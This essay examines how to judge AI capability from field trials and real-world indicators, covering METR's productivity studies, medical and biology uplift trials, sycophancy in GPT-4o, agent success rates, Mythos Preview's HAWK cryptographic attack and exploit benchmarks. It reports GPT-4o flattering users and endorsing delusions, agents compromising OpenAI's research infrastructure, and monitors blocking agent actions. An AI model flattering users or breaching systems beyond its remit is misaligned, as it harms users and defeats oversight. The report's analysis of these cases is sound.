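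In an invented example, a programmer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30, so the overall saving is 21.5%. If the programmer keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, even a perfectly run trial will show a saving of only 5%.

METR had other problems too. It had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the times were not for the same finished product.

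*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by a blogger who writes as TFD (2026), reanalyses the data to see how much the missing tasks might matter. The speed-up was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The programmer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. If half of the tasks and programmers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the true speed-up would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. The true speed-up could also be higher, because the calculations include nothing like a task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2.

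METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks, even though the project hardly needs one.

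Even the lower figures are probably too high. The respondents put their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial was finding a slowdown at about that time. The respondents and the trial's participants were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

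*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, also by METR (2026), examined a whole company. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis. The assessment was not a trial, because it had no similar company working without AI as a comparison. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

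The later evidence makes it likely that AI now speeds up many programmers, including some it slowed down in early 2025, but it doesn't establish how large the speedup is.

### What patients told the model

The expert programmers could at least recognise bad output, but most people who ask a chatbot about their health can't. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

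Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or a trusted website.

When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group was about as good as the people using the models at choosing an action, and better at naming conditions.

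The scoring somewhat exaggerates the difference between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions were more likely to count, and people named only 1.33 on average. But the control group had the same disadvantage and still did better than the people using a model.

The conversations show where the information was lost:

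| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in participants' answers, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information, and in only seven of those 16 did the person add more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

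People also had trouble picking out the relevant conditions from the model's answers. The model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

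In the table, Llama 3 performed best on its own and Command R+ performed worst. But Command R+ named a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users then gave the worst answers. Although some of these differences could be due to chance, a buyer who chose the model with the best score would have had no reason to expect the best results for patients.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

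The trial ran between August and October 2024, so it provides little evidence about how today's models would do. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms or state its advice more clearly. But a higher exam score would not be good evidence that a newer model has solved the problem, because the models in the trial already had high exam scores. The participants were also imagining an illness described on a screen, and real patients may take more care or be too frightened to think clearly.

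### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work adds another step between a model's answer and the result, because someone has to carry out the instructions by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together represented a complex virology procedure. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a participant was in.

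The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. With the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore later combined the results of all five tasks, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped a little or hindered slightly, but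 they probably didn't triple people's chances.

Results from tests on a computer are very different. The leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much models helped novices with biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four with expert results. As in the medical trial, the models often did better alone than with a person.

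These studies show that a large uplift on written tests can come with a small or undetectable one in the laboratory. Because they differ in participants and tasks, subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much manual skill matters. The laboratory trial also doesn't set an upper limit on how much AI could help novices. Its participants had four hours of training in using language models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

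### The same tool, used differently

A trial that gives people access to a tool measures the effect of access, which can be much smaller than the effect of use. For example, if an AI tutor raised the test scores of students who used it by 10 points, but only one student in five used it, the average gain across the school would be 2 points. If a teacher made sure that everyone used it, the average gain would be 10 points.

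In a third school, the tutor could even do harm, because students might let it do exercises they would have learned from and then score lower on an exam taken without it. The model would be equally capable in all three schools, so a school choosing a tutor would probably learn more from a trial in similar classrooms than from a small difference between two models on a mathematics benchmark.

In the screen recordings that METR labelled from its first trial, programmers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where they were allowed to, so low use was not much of a problem. It could matter more in the biology trial, where some people in the model group hardly used the models and 40% never uploaded an image for them to analyse. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users did better at growing cells, but usage was not randomly assigned. People who were struggling may have asked the models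 for more help, which would hide a benefit.

### Slow trials and close rivals

Trials take so long that their results usually describe old models. The medical trial appeared in February 2026, 16 months after its data collection ended. The biology trial lasted only eight weeks, but OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during that time, and participants could switch to them. Its result is therefore an average over several models. These trials are still useful for finding obstacles that a more capable model may not remove, such as patients leaving out symptoms.

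Control groups also become harder to find as models improve. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, it costs ten times as much in wages when it is randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR has considered shorter and better-paid trials. It could also assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks. But programmers who refuse to work without AI would still stay away, and METR would be less likely to detect an effect.

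Most trials compare AI with no AI, while a buyer usually wants to compare two models. If the models are nearly equal, that takes an enormous number of people. Say 44% of patients choose the right action with one model and 46% with another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs about this many answers per model:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

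That comes to about 9,700, while the medical trial collected 600 for each model. A 10-point difference would need only about 390.

METR has piloted a design that compares two models and doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of their own working time. Because METR set the task, participants couldn't hold back tasks best suited to AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

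That number doesn't measure how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with no AI. It also comes from one task with an easily measured result, and the difference might be smaller in research that requires choosing the right question. Fable 5 was already out of date when METR published the pilot on 30 November, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier. The two models in the pilot were also far apart in ability. Distinguishing Fable 5.2 from GPT-6.2 Astra this way would probably take many more participants and a range of tasks.

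## What use after release reveals

Use after release produces evidence much faster than field trials do. Within days of a launch, many people are trying the model on their own problems, and outsiders can see some of the results in sales, complaints, discoveries and accidents. A real-world indicator is an observation of this kind used as evidence of capability. But the users and their tasks are not a random sample, and the people who report the results usually have a stake in them.

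| Indicator | What it measures | How soon it arrives | Who reports it, and their interest | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference votes | Which of two answers people like better | Days | Voting sites, and developers who advertise a high rank | Style, flattery, easy questions |
| Adoption and spending | How much people use a model or pay for it | Weeks to months | Developers, who want customers and investors | Price, speed, marketing |
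| Customer reports | Whether a model helped with particular jobs | Hours to weeks | Sellers, who choose the praise, and users with a complaint | Number of users, changed settings |
| A developer's own productivity | How much AI speeds up the company's work | Months | The developer, which may want to look advanced or look safe | More computing power, a different mix of tasks |
| Discoveries | Whether a model can do something new | Months, as experts must check them | Developers and researchers, who publish their successes | Number of attempts, budget, expert help |
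| Incidents | What went wrong in use | Unpredictable | Developers, who may play them down, as well as victims and investigators | Amount of use, quality of monitoring |

### Attempts and yield

Several of these indicators count some kind of output, such as repaired bugs or new theorems. The basic relation is:

observed output = number of attempts × yield per attempt

Suppose a company's AI agents fix 100 bugs in January and 400 in June. They may have attempted 500 bugs in January and 2,000 in June, with a steady success rate of 20%. Or they may have attempted 500 in both months, with the success rate rising from 20% to 80%. Only the second case is evidence that the agents have improved, though the company gets 400 fixes in June either way.

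Yield would also rise if the staff learned to write clearer instructions, gave the agents better tools or sent them easier bugs, so it doesn't measure the model alone either.

The number of attempts can grow very quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the median member of its research organisation was using a little over $600 worth of AI agents a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI also reported in September that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Counts of the software vulnerabilities found since Mythos Preview was released have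 the same problem, because they depend on how many people are looking.

### What users like

On a public voting site, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site can turn these votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A model that leads another by d points should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. A popular site can quickly collect the roughly 1,200 votes between the two models needed to make that lead twice its standard error. Votes can separate models that are tied on benchmarks, but only by how much voters like their answers. Someone who can't tell which of two medical answers is correct may choose the friendlier one. Mondal and Bhardwaj list preference win rates among the measures that people routinely treat as signs of usefulness without good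 evidence.

OpenAI misread this kind of feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, results generally looked good on offline tests, which use prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.

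OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users soon complained that the model flattered them too much and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

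The user trial was not an independent check because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge new versions in A/B tests. It had begun using the ratings as an extra reward in training, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that counts approval, even if it has other faults. The users presumably knew what they liked, but OpenAI treated their approval as evidence that the update was good for them.

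Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the user trial looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

These changes are sensible, but one episode doesn't prove that expert impressions should always override the numbers. To find out how much weight to give those impressions, OpenAI would have to record its testers' doubts about every update and count how often trouble followed.

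### Sales, usage and complaints

Spending is a better sign of value than votes because people have to give something up. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. When Todd wrote in 2026, it was growing at a rate of 8 times a year.

This apparent acceleration may come from adding up companies that grow at different rates. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing about 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. If one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5 times a year, and another earns $1 billion and grows 10 times a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

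Price also confounds usage data. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less per token than Opus 5. A customer with a fixed budget could therefore use 25% more tokens even if the new model were no better, and revenue from that customer would stay the same however much better it was.

The most capable model isn't necessarily the one people use most. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds Claude Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for long or difficult jobs. Anthropic also suggests Opus 5.5 as the default for most tasks. A usage chart could therefore put Opus 5.5 far ahead. The chart would help someone choose a model for routine work, but it would be misleading about which model can do the hardest work.

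Customer reports give more detail about what a model can do. However, the seller chooses which reports appear on a launch page, and Mowshowitz describes the testimonials for Fable 5.2 as written by AI, though more substantial than earlier ones. Complaints come from people annoyed enough to write. Maier reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, filed 35 reports of unwarranted refusals in April 2026, more than in any previous month on record. Opus 4.7 came out that month, but not until the 16th, so the total includes two weeks without it. A tool that gains users will also get more complaints even if its quality stays the same, so complaints per thousand sessions would be more informative.

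A change of settings can also look like a change in the model. Since February 2026, Claude Code has by default let the model decide how long to think, and it hides the reasoning from the user. A customer who starts getting worse answers can't easily tell whether the model is thinking less or the work has become harder. Maier acknowledges having no evidence that Anthropic has secretly reduced the effort. A customer could investigate by rerunning the same set of old jobs every month at the same effort setting.

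### OpenAI's measurements of its own agents

AI developers see far more of their models' work than outsiders do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents finished the tasks that its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

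Averages like these hide large differences between types of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Unlike counts of code or agent hours, a success rate measures how often agents succeed at their tasks. But the researchers decide which tasks to delegate, and they learn from experience what agents are good at. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise.

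This effect could be large. Suppose agents succeed at 75% of monitoring tasks and 10% of hard coding tasks in both March and October. If monitoring grows from 20% to 55% of the tasks, and the rest are hard coding, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, although the agents haven't improved.

OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect a shift of this kind, because it found that monitoring was among the uses of agents that had grown most noticeably since January. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. OpenAI's models improved over the same months, so at least some of the rise is probably real. To find out how much, OpenAI could calculate the success rate for each type of task and give the types the same weights in both months. It could also run the model it used in March on a sample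 of October's tasks.

Judging success is difficult too. For the September report, which used tasks from January to July, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 70%. The report also counted tasks where people had helped. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the AI can complete such tasks unaided.

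One measure in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is how much of the company's research AI performs. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

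The 26% is a share of the company's work, not a success rate, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. It could rise because staff delegated more, even if the agents failed more often. Using one Claude model to rate the role of another could also bias the result, which people could check by rating a sample themselves.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, and in interviews researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the number of people asked and the wording of the questions, and noted that people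 are bad at estimating such effects.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress either. In an online discussion of Thomas Kwa's essay on productivity at Anthropic, one participant said they could test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company also had much more computing power than a year earlier, which could explain some of the increase. In its outside assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the company's acceleration. But Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration fell from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

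OpenAI's September report also has an indicator that would be harder to inflate. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions because attendance fell. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. More reliable systems could also explain the drop, but colleagues told OpenAI that agents were very good at this sort of troubleshooting.

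### One attack for $100,000

A new discovery can be stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the model can't have memorized an answer that nobody has published. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a discovery about HAWK, an experimental system for digital signatures, which computers use to check that data is authentic. HAWK is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

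A researcher at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a cryptographic method. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in the relevant kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one's data at risk. In *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, acknowledges the weakness.

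Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, more than three months after announcing Mythos Preview.

The attack proves that Mythos Preview can do original cryptographic research with that budget, that harness and a person to guide it. This is enough to worry the designers of a similar system, since an attacker may need only one success. But one success doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Anthropic widened its search after its first results, and some of the later results only slightly improved on known attacks. The two attacks it described in full were the strongest it had found.

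If a model has a chance p of success on each of n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99% chance. Someone who hears only about a success can hardly tell these models apart. But if every attempt cost $100,000, a success would cost $10 million on average with the first model and $2 million with the second.

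A lack of success is evidence of a model's limits only if people have really tried. If thirty independent attempts at a task all failed, a success rate above about 10% would be unlikely. The absence of discoveries in a field where nobody has used the model is not evidence that it can't make them.

The HAWK result also doesn't prove that earlier models would have failed. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers, which makes a large improvement likely. But a fair comparison would give an older model the same money, time, harness and human help. Human help made a difference in Anthropic's second project, on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Mythos Preview at first wrote that no improvement was possible and didn't pursue the problem. It found a better attack only after a researcher had pushed it several times to look for new ideas.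 If the researcher had given up after the first runs, the model would have seemed incapable of the work.

Experts also need time to check discoveries. Researchers can confirm that the HAWK attack works by running it, but the second result took the model a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to verify.

Estimating a success rate requires knowing about the failures too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, from the same month, says the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate applies only to problems of the kind OpenAI chose. It may need small corrections, since OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according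 to The Rundown AI. But it's much more informative than a list of successes, such as OpenAI's earlier collection of scientific case studies with GPT-5, which OpenAI itself described as "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample".

Anthropic has since worked with academics on CryptanalysisBench, a set of cryptographic problems for testing language models. Researchers can give several models the same problems and count the failures as well as the successes.

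### Incidents

An incident can show that a model is able to do something harmful and has done it under real conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service used for training and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. Developers usually have the best records of such events but also reasons to play them down, so outside investigations are valuable. METR briefly investigated the agents' behaviour in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

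The number of incidents depends on how much people use a model and how closely someone is watching. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that its monitoring system had blocked about 0.002% of the actions, or roughly 20,000. If the agents did twice as much work, that number would double without any change in their behaviour. It could also rise because the monitor got better at noticing dangerous actions, or because a new law required developers to monitor more closely. A low number doesn't prove that the agents are incapable of harm, because they may be able to do something dangerous and not do it.

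### Comparisons that isolate yield

A company can often compare a new model with its old one more fairly than these indicators allow, for example by giving both the same jobs and the same budget. An equal budget in dollars suits a buyer because it accounts for differences in price. For judging capability, it's better to give both models equal time or computation, and enough that neither is cut off early.

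A company can also have the same people switch models. If a team's share of accepted work rises from 50% to 60% after the switch, skill is less likely to explain the difference than if two different teams had used the two models. But the team may have had easier work that month, or it may have been improving anyway. Switching back to the old model temporarily would help rule out these explanations. The company should also choose who switches, rather than ask for volunteers, so that the group isn't just the keenest people.

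Staggered access deals with changes that affect everyone. The company gives the new model to some teams now and to the others later, preferably choosing the order at random. The estimated effect is:

(change in teams with access) − (change in teams still waiting)

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 62% in the first group. It also rises from 50% to 56% in the teams still waiting, because the company introduced better testing software that month. The new model then accounts for about 6 points of the first group's 12-point rise. This estimate is sound only if both groups would have changed by about the same amount without the new model, and it is too low if the waiting teams borrow the model.

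Blind review, as in METR's study of maintainers, hides who or what produced the work, but judges can still use the wrong criteria. Even if the users in OpenAI's GPT-4o trial hadn't known which version was new, they could still have preferred the one that flattered them.

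## How to weigh real-world evidence against a small score gap

A company that compares two models carefully may still get two different estimates. Suppose it wants to know how much larger a share of customer requests model A would resolve than model B. Converting the gap in benchmark scores into a difference in that share suggests an advantage of 1 percentage point for A. A trial with staggered access suggests 6 points. Both estimates are uncertain, and the company has to decide how much weight to give each.

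### Averaging two estimates

The usual method gives each estimate a weight of 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. If g₁ and g₂ are the two estimates of the gap, the combined estimate is:

(g₁/SE₁² + g₂/SE₂²) / (1/SE₁² + 1/SE₂²)

If the benchmark estimate has a standard error of 2 points and the trial estimate has one of 4, the weights are 1/4 and 1/16. The benchmarks therefore count four times as much, and the combined estimate is 2.0 points. Its standard error is 1/√(1/4 + 1/16), or about 1.8, so B could still be the better model.

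The standard errors have to include uncertainty from confounders as well as chance. If chance alone gives the trial an error of 3 points, and easier requests could have moved the result by about 2.6 points in either direction, the total error is √(3² + 2.6²), or about 4. If the company knows which way a confounder moved the result, it should also correct the estimate. For example, if A had a larger budget in the trial and this probably added 2 points, the trial's estimate should be 4 points instead of 6, which lowers the combined estimate to 1.6.

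The company can make a similar adjustment for saturation, when both models score near the maximum. If it raises the benchmark's standard error from 2 to 5 points, the trial gets more weight than the benchmark and the combined estimate rises to about 4.0 points. The standard error of that estimate also rises, to about 3.1, so the company expects a bigger gap but is less sure of it. This is only a rough fix, because saturation tends to make measured gaps too small, and a larger standard error doesn't correct for that.

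Someone who chooses these errors after seeing the results can get almost any answer between 1 and 6. It's better to choose them beforehand or show how the answer changes under several reasonable choices.

Before averaging, the company should also check whether the two estimates could be measuring the same thing. Here they differ by 5 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5, so chance could explain it. If the trial had found a 20-point gap, the formula would give 4.8 points, which neither estimate supports. The company would then learn more by finding out why the estimates disagreed than by averaging them.

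### Evidence that isn't a number

Some evidence is a yes-or-no signal, such as whether an experienced engineer asks to keep model A after trying both models. You can weigh this signal with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if A is clearly stronger divided by its probability if A isn't. Multiplying the earlier odds that A is clearly stronger by this ratio gives the new odds.

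Suppose the company starts with odds of 1:3 that A is clearly stronger, a 25% chance. Suppose also that the engineer has a 60% chance of asking to keep A if it is clearly stronger and a 30% chance if it isn't. A request is then twice as likely when A is clearly stronger, so it doubles the odds to 2:3, a 40% chance. If the engineer doesn't ask, that is evidence too, and the chance falls to 16%.

These probabilities are usually guesses, but guessing them makes people think about how a signal came about. A seller can find a happy customer for almost any model, so praise on a launch page has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind.

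The most common mistake is to count related reports as independent. Suppose there is a 25% chance that A is stronger, and five engineers each give a report that is twice as likely if A is stronger than if it isn't. If the reports are independent, they raise the chance to 91%. If all five engineers are repeating the same blog post, their reports count as one and raise it only to 40%.

Numerical estimates have the same problem. If n estimates each have a standard error of s, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average is:

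s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

The average of five independent estimates, each with an error of 4 points, has an error of 1.8 points. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average is 3.1 points, and adding more such reports cannot bring it below 2.8.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in May

In spring 2026, people disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than other models. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April.

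*How good is Mythos?*, published in May, concluded that the two models were essentially tied. It used only public numbers that could be compared directly with those of other models, so it left out partners' praise and Anthropic's accounts of particular discoveries.

Much of the evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish *The Last Ones*, the simulated attack on a company network described earlier. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, and both completed nearly the same number of steps on average. The 1.3-point gap on CyberGym was small enough to be chance, as calculated earlier.

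The May analysis also estimated how many months ahead of the trend each model was. For each benchmark, it fitted a trend line to the best scores of earlier models and worked out when the line would have reached the new model's score. Pooling the benchmarks put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Even the 90th-percentile estimates were only 2.6 and 4.8 months. The post calls this pooling a sanity check rather than a formal analysis.

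### What had changed by June

In June, Epoch AI reached a very different conclusion after combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

The two analyses differ partly because some of their evidence came from different versions of Mythos Preview. AISI's first tests and Microsoft's published result were for an early version, while Anthropic's partners had a stronger one. In May, AISI tested a newer version and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This version finished *The Last Ones* in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to finish a second exercise, *Cooling Tower*, which it did in three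 of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to prove much. More than a third of the time, two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three. But the new version also did much better than GPT-5.5 on tests created after the argument began.

The two analyses also disagreed about CyberGym. *How good is Mythos?* considered it unsaturated and called it the strongest evidence against a big jump. Epoch AI suspects it is essentially saturated. About 5% of its task descriptions are too vague, and the instructions don't make clear that a model must use the particular flaw it was given. According to Anthropic, leading models can crash the software at least 95% of the time if they are allowed to use any flaw. Models may therefore be losing points for using the wrong flaw rather than for lack of ability.

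Averaging the May and June estimates would be a mistake. If we treat their ranges as roughly symmetrical, the May estimate for Mythos Preview has a standard error of about 1.4 months and the June estimate about 3, so the formula would give a combined lead over the trend of about 1.9 months. The May estimate gets most of the weight because it looks more precise, but much of its data comes from a weaker version of the model. The two analyses also share several benchmarks, so they aren't independent. The June estimate is the better starting point for anyone interested in the version that partners used.

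The June estimate still doesn't measure the gap between the two models very well. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead of the trend line and the other model was 7 months ahead, but GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later, so the gap is only about 3.5 months. The models' intervals also overlap, but they can't simply be subtracted, because an error in the trend line would move both models in the same direction and hardly change the gap.

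### Ninety-five tasks that only one model solved

A benchmark with results for each task gives a more direct answer. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models two hours to turn each of 898 known flaws in real software into a working attack. An attack counted only if it used the given flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120.

Both models solved 91 of the tasks, only Mythos Preview solved another 66, and only GPT-5.5 solved another 29. The gap is 4.1 percentage points, and the formula for paired results gives it a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval of 2.0 to 6.2 points. Some tasks are related, which makes the true standard error larger, but it would have to be nearly double 1.1 points before chance could plausibly explain the gap.

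The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as success:

| Number of tasks | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in using the given flaw | 157 | 120 |
| Broke in by any route | 226 | 210 |
| Used the given flaw, Linux kernel only | 12 | 22 |
| Used the given flaw, standard defences switched on | 45 | 21 |

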